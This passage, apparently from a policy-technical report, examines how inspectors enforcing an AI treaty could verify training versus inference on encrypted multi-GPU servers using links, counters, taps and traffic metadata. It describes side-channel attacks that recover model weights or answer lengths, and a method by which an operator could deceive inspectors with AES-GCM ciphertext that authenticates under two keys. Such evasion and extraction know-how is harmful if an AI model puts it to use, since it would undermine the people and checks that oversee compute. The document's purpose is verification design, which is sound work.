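4. Restore the link, repeat the test for the other GPUs and seal the chassis.

This would take some time, because a GPU that loses its link may need a restart. The inspector would also have to check that the GPUs could not respond through any other connection. Inside an eight-GPU server, the NVLinks are fixed wiring on the circuit board, so identifying a GPU's position would also identify its NVLinks. If NVLink cables join several servers, the inspector would need to check the cables separately.

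An inspector would need seals and cameras to show that nobody moved a GPU afterwards. Some DCGM fields could help, including a count of how often an NVLink has gone down at the physical level and a notice when the driver attaches to a GPU or releases it. If a count rose unexpectedly, the inspector would have a reason to open the chassis. But these readings come from the operator's software, so a steady count would be weak evidence that nothing had happened.

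If NVIDIA's servers used PCIe link encryption (IDE) with TDISP, a fake device could still forward the authentication messages. But it would not have the link keys, so it would also have to forward all the encrypted traffic, which would be much harder at PCIe speeds. The inspector would still have to trust the processor, which sets those keys.

### Performance counters and the register scan

A GPU's performance counters record, for example, how busy its arithmetic units are and how many bytes it has sent. Full confidential mode disables them, but development mode leaves them on, as a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Is "CC mode = on" available?* confirms.

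An inspector might therefore ask the operator to use development mode. The GPU would fail NVIDIA's standard attestation, so the inspector would need a special policy that accepts this mode. Development mode might also not work with eight Hopper GPUs, because the R580 notes list profiling tools as unsupported in Protected PCIe mode.

The host could also get information from the GPU's registers, small storage locations that hold its settings and status. On an ordinary server, the host can read them through a range of PCIe addresses called BAR0. Confidential mode activates a filter that hides most of this range from the host.

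Gu and colleagues measured how much the filter hides on an H100. They wrote a program that read all 16 megabytes of the window four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads, and ran it with confidential mode off and then on.

| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | About 11.8% | 99.78% |
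| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

In confidential mode, the filter cuts the number of fields that return a value from about 333,000 to 1,042. The meaning of most of those 1,042 is unknown. NVIDIA does not describe the registers publicly, and its open-source code mentions only a few of them. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what the exposed registers do and why the host needs them.

More than 1,042 registers could be readable. The filter returns zero for hidden registers, so they look the same as unused addresses and readable registers that contain zero. For example, an error counter on a healthy GPU could be readable but have been left out of the count because it returned zero.

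The host can read the pointer that advances when a new fault report arrives, so at least one open register changes with the GPU's activity. It is unknown whether any of the others count traffic. Someone could find out by repeating the scan during copies of known size and looking for values that grew in proportion, but Gu and colleagues do not report such a test. Even if a test found a counter, a firmware update could hide it, and the inspector would have no documentation to rely on.

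### The management controller

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the baseboard management controller (BMC) on an ordinary server gives technicians the GPU inventory, temperatures, firmware updates and performance counters. Confidential mode reduces this to "an anonymous card health-only level of detail". It also disables JTAG, an interface for debugging chips.

NVIDIA does not specify what counts as card health. Temperature probably does, and power might. If the BMC can still read a GPU's power use, the readings would show an inspector roughly when the GPU was working, but not how much data it exchanged. "Anonymous" is also unclear. It may mean only that the readings contain nothing about the tenant. If they also omit the GPU's serial number, an inspector would have trouble matching them to a certificate.

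The restriction applies to information from the GPU, so the BMC should still be able to read the server's own sensors, such as those for the power supplies and fans. Those readings cover the whole machine, and Nertney and Mandakolathur do not mention a signature on any of them.

### Byte counters for PCIe and NVLink

DCGM lists many traffic counters, which appear to provide most of what an inspector could want from a link without tapping it. For PCIe, it lists the bytes the GPU has sent and received, as a rate and as a running total. For NVLink, it lists the same figures for the whole GPU and for each link. The switches have counters for each port and for the whole chip.

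NVIDIA warns, however, that some GPUs and drivers may not support every listed field. The list also does not show which fields are available in which confidential modes. Readers can infer some of the missing information from how NVIDIA groups the fields.

NVIDIA classes the main PCIe counters and one set of NVLink counters as profiling fields. These probably depend on the performance counters, so full confidential mode probably disables them. Another set of NVLink counters, which gives the total packets and bytes a GPU has sent and received, is not among the profiling fields and may still work in confidential mode. This set exists only from the fifth generation of NVLink, which Blackwell uses.

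The operator's software would be the first to read any GPU counters still available in confidential mode, because DCGM gets its data through the GPU driver, which in that mode runs in the CVM rather than on the host. The same is probably true of the switches' counters on Hopper. On Blackwell, the host may control the switches, in which case it could perhaps read their counters without going through the CVM.

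The processor can also count traffic at its own end of a link. *NVIDIA Tegra410 SoC Uncore Performance Monitoring Unit (PMU)*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes an NVIDIA processor chip with separate monitoring units for PCIe and for NVLink-C2C, a direct link between chips. Disabling the GPU's counters should not affect those in the processor, though the kernel documentation does not discuss confidential mode. The eight-GPU servers covered here use Intel or AMD processors, so they would need equivalent monitoring units from those companies.

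| Counter | Single-GPU modes | Hopper, Protected PCIe | Blackwell, multi-GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU's PCIe bytes | Probably off; readable from the CVM in development mode | Probably off | Probably off |
| GPU's NVLink bytes, profiling fields | No traffic | Probably off | Probably off |
| GPU's NVLink packet and byte totals | No traffic | Not available on this generation | Possibly readable from the CVM |
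| Switch port bytes | No traffic | Possibly readable from the CVM | Possibly readable from the host |
| Processor's PCIe counters, if it has them | Possibly readable from the host | Possibly readable from the host | Possibly readable from the host |

Most of this table is inference. Anyone with the right servers could check much of it by running DCGM in each mode and noting which fields return a value, but nobody seems to have published the results. The results could also change with the software. A user in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* found that NVLink did not show up in a CVM with eight GPUs before driver 590 made it work.

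None of the documentation describes a signature on any of these counters. Attestation can show that the GPU's firmware is genuine, which is some reason to trust the count inside the chip. But the count then passes through the driver and DCGM, or through the host's software, before it reaches the inspector. To produce a signed reading, the firmware would have to sign the count and the inspector's nonce with the attestation key, and NVIDIA documents no such function.

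Even if everyone were honest, a counter would give the inspector only an upper limit on the size of a batch. DCGM's PCIe byte counts include headers as well as payloads. If the counter included a 12-byte header for each of the 513 packets in the earlier batch of 131,072 bytes, it would rise by about 137,000 bytes. It would also count the driver's commands and any other traffic since the last reading.

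The NVLink totals on Blackwell count packets as well as bytes, so dividing bytes by packets gives the average packet size. If Blackwell still used the V100's packet sizes, an average near 128 bytes would suggest that GPU kernels were moving most of the data, and an average near 256 bytes would suggest that the copy engines were. The list does not specify whether this field's byte count includes headers, which would raise the average.

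Counters are worse at showing which GPUs exchanged data. With eight GPUs, an inspector could get at most eight totals for data sent and eight for data received. But each GPU can send to seven others, which makes 56 possible flows, and many combinations of flows would give the same 16 totals. A tap on a link with readable addresses could separate the flows. So could a switch that counted traffic between each pair of ports, but DCGM lists no such counter.

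The documentation for the switch counters may also be out of date. It lists 18 ports, numbered 0 to 17, but each switch in a Hopper server connects 36 links on average, because eight GPUs with 18 links each share four switches. Unless NVIDIA has extended the counters without updating the documentation, an inspector would see only about half of the traffic through each switch.

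## What transfer sizes and timing reveal about a workload

Even a complete and accurate record of a server's transfers would list only their sizes, times and endpoints. To conclude from it that the GPUs were training a model, an inspector would need to know what traffic training produces on each link and how it differs from the traffic produced by answering users (inference). Much of this can be calculated, because the model's shape and the way software divides it among GPUs largely determine how much data the GPUs exchange. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) works through the calculation for training. The same reasoning extends to inference, because a model processes a prompt in the same way as it processes a batch in the first half of a training step.

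### The volume of an all-reduce

When GPUs share the work on a model, much of their NVLink traffic usually comes from all-reduces. For large messages, software often uses a ring. It arranges N GPUs in a circle and cuts each GPU's message, of size M, into N equal pieces. In every round, each GPU sends one piece to its neighbor, which adds it to its own copy. After N − 1 rounds, each GPU holds the finished sum for one piece. The GPUs then pass the finished pieces around the circle in another N − 1 rounds. Each GPU has now sent 2(N − 1) pieces of size M/N, so

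data sent per GPU = 2(N − 1)/N × M

With eight GPUs the factor is 1.75, which gives the 28 gigabytes per GPU in the earlier example with 16 gigabytes of gradients.

Software can also arrange the GPUs as a tree. The average volume per GPU stays the same, but GPUs in the middle of the tree send more than those at the ends. With eight GPUs, a tree needs about 6 rounds instead of the ring's 14, which suits small messages. In the simplest method, every GPU sends its whole message to all the others, which takes 7M per GPU, four times as much as the ring. If the switch does the addition, the volume falls to 1.125M per GPU. An observer who knew the volume but not the method could misjudge the message size by a factor of six.

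### An 80-layer model on eight GPUs

The figures in this example are calculated, not measured. The model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, meaning it represents each token as 8,192 numbers. Eight GPUs share it by tensor parallelism, which splits every layer between them. Each batch has 8,192 tokens, and each number takes two bytes.

Every layer has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which handles each token separately. In both parts, each GPU computes only a partial result, and the GPUs have to add these up before they can continue. This takes two all-reduces per layer. The message contains the numbers for every token in the batch:

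M = 8,192 tokens × 8,192 numbers × 2 bytes = 134,217,728 bytes = 128 MiB

In each all-reduce of a 128 MiB message (a MiB is 2²⁰ bytes), each GPU sends 1.75 times that amount, or 224 MiB. Training also has a backward pass, which computes the gradients and needs two more all-reduces per layer. With four all-reduces in each of the 80 layers, a training batch takes 320, and each GPU sends about 75.2 GB. A batch of prompts has no backward pass, so it takes half as many all-reduces and each GPU sends half as much data. When the model generates text, it produces one new token per user at each step, so with 64 users the message shrinks to 1 MiB.

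| | Training, one batch | Prompt processing, one batch | Generation, one token for each of 64 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 8,192 | 8,192 | 64 |
| All-reduces | 320 | 160 | 160 |
| Message size | 128 MiB | 128 MiB | 1 MiB |
| Sent over NVLink, per GPU | 75.2 GB | 37.6 GB | 0.29 GB |
| The same, per token | 9.2 MB | 4.6 MB | 4.6 MB |
| Token numbers entering over PCIe | 32 KiB | 32 KiB | At most 256 bytes |
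| Results returning over PCIe | Occasional progress figures | One token per prompt | 256 bytes |

The PCIe link carries almost nothing in comparison. In training, each GPU sends about 2.3 million bytes over NVLink for every byte of token numbers that enters the server's GPUs. The 32 KiB figure assumes four bytes per token number, but many training programs use eight, and some send a second copy of the text, shifted by one position, for the model to predict. The true amount could therefore be four times as high, which would still be tiny compared with the NVLink traffic.

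An inspector can't distinguish training from inference by NVLink traffic volume alone, because two batches of prompts produce as much traffic as one training batch. Nor can they distinguish prompt processing from generation this way. Generating a total of 8,192 tokens for 64 users takes 128 steps, which together produce the same 37.6 GB as a batch of prompts. Prompt processing and generation do differ in message size, and in their PCIe traffic, because generation sends a few hundred bytes back to the processor after every step. But serving software often mixes the two in one batch, so real messages would fall anywhere between the two sizes.

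Timing could distinguish one training batch from two batches of prompts. For a small model on eight GPUs, Avesani and colleagues assume that each layer takes 3 milliseconds in the forward pass and 6 in the backward pass, so an all-reduce would occur every 1.5 milliseconds and then every 3. In the 80-layer model, a training batch would appear as 160 all-reduces followed by another 160 at about twice the spacing, while two batches of prompts would keep the same spacing throughout. The difference would be less clear if transfers took up most of the time.

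An observer would need fine time resolution to see this rhythm. A 128-MiB message takes about a millisecond at the 156 GB/s that Asad and Grunseid measured for encrypted all-reduces on four B200s. A counter read once a second would combine hundreds of messages into one total and lose the pattern, but a tap with readable packet lengths would probably preserve it.

An observer who could pick out single messages might learn a good deal about the model. Counting 160 all-reduces per batch of prompts suggests 80 layers. The message size gives the number of tokens multiplied by the width, but not either one alone, since 16,384 tokens in a model of width 4,096 would also make 128 MiB. The size of the weights can separate the two. A standard layer has about 12 × width² weights, so this model has about 64 billion, or 129 GB at two bytes each. An observer who had recorded 129 GB entering the GPUs at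 startup could use that and the number of layers to find the width, and then the number of tokens.

Real models depart from these proportions, so the result would be approximate. But the inspector could use it to estimate a training run's total computation, which a treaty might limit. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, each training batch in the illustration takes about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations.

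### Other ways of dividing the model

The figures depend heavily on how the operator divides the work. All rows in the table keep the same width, number of layers and batch size, but the last row is necessarily a different model because it replaces each feed-forward part with many smaller "experts" and sends each token to eight of them.

| Division of the work | Sent per GPU, training batch | Sent per GPU, prompt batch |
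|---|---|---|
| Every layer split, ring all-reduce | 75.2 GB | 37.6 GB |
| Every layer split, forward pass repeated to save memory | 112.7 GB | Does not apply |
| Every layer split, addition in the switch | 48.3 GB | 24.2 GB |
| Pipeline of eight stages, for a GPU in the middle | 0.27 GB | 0.13 GB |
| Sharded weights, collected when needed | 338 GB | Rarely used |
| Experts spread over the GPUs | 37.6 GB | 18.8 GB |

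In the second row, the GPUs discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. This repeats the forward pass's all-reduces, so a training batch matches three batches of prompts rather than two. The third row probably applies only in ordinary mode, because addition in the switch seems to be unavailable in confidential mode.

A pipeline gives each GPU a stage of ten consecutive layers. The GPUs exchange data only at the boundaries between stages, where 128 MiB passes forward and, in training, another 128 MiB passes back. Software usually cuts the batch into smaller parts to keep all the stages busy, but Avesani and colleagues show that this changes the size and timing of the transfers without changing the total amount of data. A pipeline may be the easiest arrangement for an inspector to interpret, because in inference nearly all of the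 data flows from the first stage to the last. A large return flow would therefore suggest training.

With sharded weights, each GPU stores an eighth of every layer. It collects the rest before using the layer, does so again in the backward pass, and then distributes the gradients among the GPUs. The volume of traffic depends on the size of the model and hardly on the number of tokens. An observer who saw 338 GB and assumed tensor parallelism would infer a batch more than four times its real size.

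The figures for experts assume that each token's eight experts are spread evenly over the GPUs. In practice the choice of experts depends on the text, so the volumes would vary between GPUs and between batches.

If the model fits on one GPU, the operator can also give each GPU a complete copy. In training, the GPUs then exchange nothing until the weight update, when they add up their gradients. For the 8-billion-weight model in the earlier example, this exchange is the 28 gigabytes per GPU, however many tokens the GPUs have processed. In inference, the copies don't need to communicate. Eight busy GPUs with idle NVLinks are therefore probably serving users with a model that fits on one GPU, though they could also be training eight unrelated small models.

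An expected volume therefore helps an inspector little unless the operator declares how the job is divided. The inspector could partly check that declaration, because different ways of dividing a job differ in message size, direction and regularity as well as in volume.

### Loading, checkpoints and weight updates

Loading the 80-layer model sends 129 GB over PCIe, or about 16 GB to each of the eight GPUs. Training and inference both begin with this load, unless the operator trains a new model from random weights generated on the GPUs. Its size reveals how many bytes the weights take up, but not how many weights there are. Most of the models that Asad and Grunseid served used 4-bit or 8-bit weights, which would cut the 129 GB load to a quarter or a half.

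A checkpoint goes the other way, from the GPUs to the processor, and is much larger. Training software normally saves both the weights and the state of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts them. In a common setup, these take 14 bytes per weight in total, or 902 GB for this model and 113 GB per GPU. This is consistent with Avesani and colleagues' estimate that training needs 4 to 10 times as much memory as the model alone. Asad and Grunseid measured 10.7 GB/s for copies from a B200 in confidential mode. At that speed, a checkpoint would take at least 10 seconds, during which every GPU in the server would send the same amount of data to the processor.

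Few transfers in inference resemble a training checkpoint. A server may move parts of its key-value cache to system memory, but the amount depends on what users have written, whereas checkpoints are always the same size. An inspector might have to wait for a checkpoint, because the operator decides how often to save one, and the operator could also disguise it.

Training across several servers leaves a more frequent trace. Avesani and colleagues give 3.2 million tokens as the batch size for GPT-3, a 175-billion-weight model from 2020. One such update would take about 390 of the illustration's much smaller batches. If ten servers shared the work, each would process 39 batches, and each of its GPUs would send about 2.9 terabytes over NVLink. The servers would then add up their gradients, and by the ring formula with N = 10, each GPU would have to send about 29 GB to other servers. In confidential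 mode, as of 2025, that data has to cross PCIe to the CVM, so an observer without access to NVLink could still record a large burst at every update.

Inference can also require large transfers between servers. Some operators process prompts on one server and generate the answers on another, so they have to send the key-value cache between the two. These transfers would occur after prompts arrive, while gradient exchanges in training would recur at the same size and at nearly regular intervals.

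Reinforcement learning would be harder to classify. The model generates many answers, a program scores them, and the training software uses the scores to adjust the weights. The GPUs may spend most of their time generating text, so most of their traffic would look like inference. Repeated weight loading might be the best sign of training, because the GPUs that generate text need the new weights after each update, while an ordinary inference server can keep the same weights for weeks. But if the same GPUs both generate text and update the weights, the new weights might never cross PCIe.

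### Early attacks on GPU traffic

For years, researchers have recovered information about neural networks from a computer's internal links, but some of their methods needed data that confidential mode now encrypts. In *Hermes Attack* (2020), Zhu, Cheng and colleagues attached a commercial protocol analyzer to the PCIe link of three consumer GPUs. They ran models they knew and built a database linking each GPU kernel's binary code to the type of layer it computes. They then recorded the PCIe traffic of an unknown model while it processed a single image, and looked up its kernels in the database.

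In 5 to 17 minutes, the attack recovered the architecture and every weight of a small digit-recognition network and two standard image-recognition networks. The copies scored exactly the same as the originals on 10,000 test images. The attack depended on reading the commands, kernel code and weights in the payloads, all of which encryption hides. Only the preparatory step would still work, in which Zhu and colleagues used packet tags to match data to requests and put the packets in order. That step matters to an inspector because only 1% to 2% of the recorded packets were useful and the rest had to be filtered out.

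*DeepSniffer* (2020), by Hu, Liang and colleagues, aimed to recover only a model's architecture. Gu and colleagues cite it together with Hermes as proof that snooping on memory and PCIe buses can reveal a model. *DeepSniffer* did not need the payloads, because it used a trained program to infer the sequence of layers from measurements such as the volume of memory reads and writes. Encrypting the data would leave these volumes unchanged, but an inspector would have trouble obtaining them because they include traffic between the GPU and its own memory, which in Hopper and Blackwell GPUs sits inside the same package as the processor.

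Invisible Probe inferred the architecture of machine-learning models from timing alone, according to *USBSnoop* (Ranney, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A network card that shared PCIe lanes with a GPU kept transferring data and measured the delays, which grew when the GPU used the link. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a defense against model theft, describes attacks of this kind as much weaker than those that recover weights, because they reveal only "coarse properties like model size or architecture". That limit would be an advantage for a treaty inspector, because model size is close to what the inspector wants to know and an operator might accept a method that could not expose the weights.

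### Training jobs recognized from network records

The strongest evidence that metadata can identify training comes from networks between servers. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, wanted to diagnose slow training jobs on a commercial platform whose customers do not disclose what they run. Their system uses only flow records, which network switches produce for each stretch of traffic between two endpoints. A record gives the start time, the duration, the size, the source, the destination and the switches involved. The system works in four steps:

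1. It groups GPUs that communicate with each other, and merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers. Each group is then one job.
2. For each pair of GPUs, it finds the boundaries between training steps from the gaps in the traffic, which are much longer between steps than within them.
3. It counts how many different flow sizes occur within a step. If there is usually only one, it labels the two GPUs as neighbors in a pipeline. If there are several, it labels them as copies of the model that share gradients.
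4. It corrects mistakes by comparing pairs. If GPU A shares gradients with B, and B shares them with C, then A and C must do so too.

On a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, the system found 19 training jobs from one minute of records, and the platform's staff confirmed the result by hand. On five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, where the correct answers were known, it labeled every communicating pair correctly from one minute of records. Without the fourth step, its accuracy was 96.00% with one minute of records and 99.61% with ten. In a separate test with 1,024 GPUs, it reconstructed the timeline of each training step with an error of no more than 0.3% compared with the training software's logs.

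These numbers come from a production system running several kinds of model. None of the steps reads a payload, so encryption itself should not affect them. But the system does less than an inspector would need. It assumes that the jobs are training jobs, and Jiang and colleagues report no test of whether it can tell training from inference. They could also check its results only on jobs run inside their own organization, where nobody had a reason to mislead the system. Since the switches carry only traffic between servers, the system would miss a job that stayed within one server.

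Confidential mode might also make it harder to tell which GPU sent each flow, which the system needs to know. This is usually easy on an ordinary training cluster, because each GPU has its own network card. When all traffic has to pass through the CVM, software there can send any GPU's data through any card, and may combine or split transfers on the way. The records would still show which servers were working together. It is unclear whether the flow sizes would still distinguish pipeline traffic from gradient sharing, because the third step relies on how the platform's software happened to split its traffic.

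### Output length from memory delays

Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent result for inference in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*. They ran a language model on one GPU and a spy program on another in the same server. The spy program repeatedly timed reads of its own buffer in system memory. These reads slowed down when the first GPU sent data to system memory, because both GPUs were competing for the same memory controller.

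The slowdown lasted as long as the model was writing its answer, so the spy could estimate the answer's length. Across five models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, the estimated and real lengths had a rank correlation of 0.99 (1 would mean the spy ranked every answer correctly by length). The spy could also tell refusals from answers when a model's refusals were short and its answers long. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was up to 95.5% (guessing would give 50%).

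However, the attack needs a model that keeps sending data to system memory while it generates text, as happens when part of the model is stored there. It did not work against a standard combination of serving software whose transfers came in short bursts. Even with a suitable model, the complete procedure succeeded on only about two thirds of newly started victim programs, because the spy often misjudged where one answer ended and the next began.

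Song and colleagues show that the channel crosses the boundaries between processes, containers and user accounts, but they do not list confidential virtual machines among those boundaries. The bounce buffer might weaken the channel considerably, because the spy's slowdown depends on how many different memory pages the victim touches, not on how fast the victim transfers data. At 4 GB/s, a transfer spread over a large area had a strong effect, while one that kept reusing a small area had almost none. The effect grew until the area reached about 24 MiB. A half-megabyte bounce buffer that is refilled repeatedly is far smaller than that, but the driver may use many such buffers at once, and it seems that nobody has measured their total area.

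An inspector with a tap would not need to compete for memory, since the tap would record the length and time of each transfer directly. The experiment still shows how much an observer can learn from a single quantity. In generation, the number of steps equals the length of the answer, so anyone who can detect each step can work out that length. Operators who promise their users privacy might therefore object to a tap with precise timing, even one that discards all payloads.

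### Predicting leakage without a test

Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic*, approach the problem from theory. They prove that, under certain conditions, encrypted traffic must reveal something about the application that produced it. Let X be the application and Y the features that an observer records, such as packet lengths and times. The amount that Y reveals about X, in bits, is at least

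I(X; Y) ≥ 1/(2 ln 2) × (ρ(Δ − 2LC)/2)²

Here Δ is the difference between two applications in the average of some traffic statistic before transmission. C limits how much the system reshapes the traffic in transit, L is how sensitive the statistic is to reshaping, and ρ is the share of the remaining difference that reaches the observer. The result holds only if Δ is greater than 2LC, meaning that reshaping does not erase the difference.

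The theorem was written for internet traffic, but its structure fits GPU links. Training and generation differ widely in message size, so Δ is large. An operator who cares about speed will not pad every 1-MiB message to 128 MiB, so C should be small. However, the theorem gives an inspector little reassurance. If the remaining difference is 0.2 and ρ is 1, the guaranteed leak is about 0.007 bits, while telling two equally likely workloads apart takes one bit. The real leak may be much larger, but only an experiment can show that. An operator willing to lose speed could also make C large enough to remove the guarantee.

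No such experiment seems to have been published for an encrypted Blackwell server. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed, Gu and colleagues' timing test covered only the driver's housekeeping transfers on a Hopper GPU, and the NVLink contention experiments used older, unencrypted GPUs. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, reports that nobody has systematically studied side channels specific to language models, such as access to the key-value cache, inside protected environments.

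An experiment on such a server would have to vary the software as well as the workload. Asad and Grunseid found that a single B200 lost 35% to 39% of its speed in confidential mode when it ran one common serving program as shipped. The loss fell to less than 1% after they recorded each step in a CUDA graph and applied fixes to the program. The intervals between tokens would therefore differ between the two configurations, even with the same model and users, and a classifier trained on the timing of one might fail on the other. Message sizes should be more reliable, because the model and the batch determine them.

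The accuracy would also have to be very high. If an inspector checked 1,000 inference servers every hour with a classifier that mistook inference for training 1% of the time, there would be about 240 false alarms a day. Since a large training run lasts for weeks, the inspector could wait until a server had looked like training for a whole day before investigating. This would remove alarms caused by random errors, but not those caused by a legitimate job that always resembles training, such as one that reads long documents in large batches and writes almost nothing.

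## Where taps could be placed and what verification proposals need from them

A tap close to the GPU would record nearly everything the chip exchanges, but it would have to keep up with terabytes per second on connections that NVIDIA did not design for outside access. Farther out, the links are slower and suitable equipment can be bought, but most of the traffic never gets that far. Some proposals for verifying AI treaties need the data itself, while others need only its volume.

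### From the GPU package to the outer wires

| Position | Approximate speed | Protocol | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the GPU package, between the GPU and its memory | Several TB/s | Internal to the package | None known |
| NVLink | 1.8 TB/s per Blackwell GPU, both directions together | Proprietary | None known to be on public sale |
| PCIe, at the GPU | 64 GB/s each way | Open standard | Commercial analyzers |
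| Network card | 50 to 100 GB/s | Ethernet or InfiniBand, mostly open | Commercial taps, up to 50 GB/s |
| Data center's outer wires | 12.5 GB/s on a typical link | Ethernet, open | Commercial taps |

What the tap could read depends on the confidential mode only at the NVLink position.

| Position | Single-GPU modes | Hopper, Protected PCIe | Blackwell, multi-GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the GPU package | Probably plaintext | Probably plaintext | Probably plaintext |
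| NVLink | No traffic | Plaintext | Ciphertext; readable fields unknown |
| PCIe, at the GPU | Ciphertext, readable headers | Ciphertext, readable headers | Ciphertext, readable headers |
| Network card and outer wires | Whatever the CVM's software sends, normally encrypted | The same | The same |

In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) judge that tapping individual chips would be very difficult, because someone would have to replace or modify some of the most advanced parts of the machine. They consider taps between servers or racks less difficult, because those links are slower, more modular and more openly specified. But such taps also capture less traffic. In the earlier example of an 80-layer model split across eight GPUs, the 75 gigabytes that each GPU sends per training batch would never reach a network card.

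PCIe lies between these extremes. The reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* that called NVLink analyzers hard to obtain assumed, correctly, that PCIe ones are easier to get. The copy speeds of 55 to 57 GB/s in ordinary mode fit a link with 16 lanes at 32 gigatransfers per second (GT/s), the PCIe 5.0 rate. Analyzers for twice that rate have been available since June 2023, when Teledyne LeCroy (2023), a maker of test equipment, announced one for 16 lanes at 64 GT/s. The company also sells interposers, boards that sit between a card and its slot to capture the signal, and its *Summit M64i Protocol Analyzer and Exerciser* lists a 16-lane model for the same speed. Link encryption does not seem to be an obstacle, since the company offers a demonstration of analyzing traffic encrypted with IDE.

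These products are built for debugging, so an inspector could not rely on one for unattended monitoring. According to Teledyne LeCroy's *PCIe 6.0 Technology*, the analyzer has 64 GB of memory for recorded traffic. That memory would fill in just over a second at 57 GB/s, or in about six seconds at the 10 to 12 GB/s usual in confidential mode. For weeks of monitoring, the inspector would need a device that summarizes packets as they pass. The slot interposers suit GPUs sold as cards, but the GPUs in eight-GPU servers normally sit on a shared circuit board, so a tap there would need a different attachment point.

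### Baker and colleagues' sampling protocol

Baker and colleagues want taps to show that a cluster ran the work its operator declared and nothing else of any size. They sketch the following procedure:

1. The two parties install tamper-evident taps on the connections of every GPU, or at a higher level, such as one per server.
2. The taps log random samples of everything that enters or leaves, including GPU kernels.
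3. On chips that both parties have secured, the inspector re-runs some of the kernels to check that their instructions do what the operator claims.
4. The inspector compares the logged kernels and data with the declared program.

The taps have to sample traffic because a full record from each tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds. The inspector would also need cameras, barriers and sensors to ensure that no significant traffic bypassed the taps.

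Baker and colleagues call the fourth step an unsolved problem. The inspector could work out from the declared program what the kernels and data should look like, or try to reconstruct the program from the kernels. Neither method can yet withstand an operator trying to defeat it. The number of devices is another difficulty, because a treaty would require millions of taps if each GPU had its own. One tap per rack would be cheaper but leave a larger margin of error.

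The operator would also have reason to worry, since a tap that copies payloads could be used to spy on it. Baker and colleagues suggest using simple, open designs that all parties have examined, physically scanning the finished taps, and destructively inspecting a random sample. The operator could also limit how much data the taps send out.

The whole procedure depends on reading payloads, which confidential mode prevents. NVIDIA encrypts kernels before they cross PCIe, so the second step would log only ciphertext and the inspector would have nothing to re-run or compare. Even in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, where an NVLink tap could read the data, the kernels would still arrive encrypted. Baker and colleagues also suggest an optional check in which a tap fills a cluster's memory with known data and reads it back, to show that nothing else was stored there. This would fail too, because a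 GPU in confidential mode would reject data from a tap that had no key.

Encryption leaves the sizes and times of transfers measurable, so a network tap can be useful even without the key. Baker and colleagues write that taps are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the operator shares the key, which is true of their protocol but too strong as a general statement. A tap that kept only sizes and times would also avoid the storage problem, because it could reduce a 128-MiB message to a few dozen bytes.

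They offer two ways around encryption. The operator could disclose keys, but only to chips that it oversees. Or it could leave confidential mode off in normal operation and switch it on for occasional tests on a small part of the hardware. The second option conflicts with *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which calls for encryption of all data on links, such as NVLink, between AI chips that handle protected weights. An operator following that standard could not offer an inspector plaintext links, so payload checks would depend on the operator disclosing keys.

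### Checking a disclosure against recorded ciphertext

Suppose a tap has recorded the ciphertext of the earlier batch of 131,072 bytes, and the operator later hands over what it claims was the plaintext. Without the key, the inspector can check only the length of that plaintext. With AES-GCM, for any false message of the right length, some key stream would turn it into the recorded ciphertext, and the inspector cannot tell whether that key stream was the one used.

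With the key and the initialization vector (IV), the inspector can decrypt the message and recompute its authentication tag. For a ciphertext of *m* blocks with no extra authenticated data, the tag is

T = C₁Hᵐ⁺¹ + C₂Hᵐ + … + C*ₘ*H² + LH + S

where L encodes the message length, H is a block that AES derives from the key, and S is a block that it derives from the key and the IV. The arithmetic takes place in a finite field with 2¹²⁸ elements. If the operator encrypted the message normally and decides only later to lie about it, any wrong key it tries has about one chance in 2¹²⁸ of giving the recorded tag. The lie would fail.

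An operator who plans ahead can make a message that passes authentication under two keys, because GCM does not tie a ciphertext to a single key. The operator chooses the real key and a false one, leaves one 16-byte block of the message free, and solves for the value of that block that gives the same tag under both keys. This is easy because the block is the only unknown in a linear equation. The GPU would accept the message under the real key, while the inspector would accept it under the false key and get a different plaintext.

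The false plaintext would be hard to make convincing. Once the operator has chosen what a block decrypts to under the real key, what it decrypts to under the false key looks random. If the batch is supposed to contain four-byte token numbers from a vocabulary of 128,000, a random value would be a valid token about 0.003% of the time. The trick would work better with data that already looks random, such as compressed files, so an inspector should be suspicious of large transfers declared as that kind of data.

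A recording of the session's first messages could probably rule out the trick. In the usual form of SPDM key exchange, the driver and the GPU each send a public number unencrypted and keep a private one, and the GPU signs its reply. Either private number, combined with the other side's public number, gives the shared secret from which all 44 session keys derive. If the tap had recorded this exchange, the operator could later disclose the driver's private number, and the inspector could derive the keys instead of trusting the operator to report them truthfully. This is an inference from the protocol, and the method would work only if the inspector knew exactly how NVIDIA derives the keys.

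The operator would have to save the private number, or the keys themselves, while the session was running, because nobody can recover the keys from the GPU after a reset. The inspector also could not tell a key lost in a crash from one the operator deliberately destroyed. A treaty could treat missing keys as a violation, or require the operator to deposit them in encrypted form at the start of each session. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this kind of arrangement as cryptographic escrow, in which a party commits to its full record at the beginning and reveals parts of it later.

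Disclosure would expose far more than the message in question. Each copy-engine key covers all the program data sent in one direction through that engine throughout the session, and anyone with the driver's private number could decrypt every channel. The check would therefore have to take place in a facility that both parties secure, and only the result could leave it.

For bounce-buffer traffic, a tap should also record whole transfers, or at least whole encrypted chunks of about half a megabyte, rather than individual packets. An inspector who had 50 of the batch's 513 packets and knew their positions could decrypt them, but could not check the tag, which covers the entire message.

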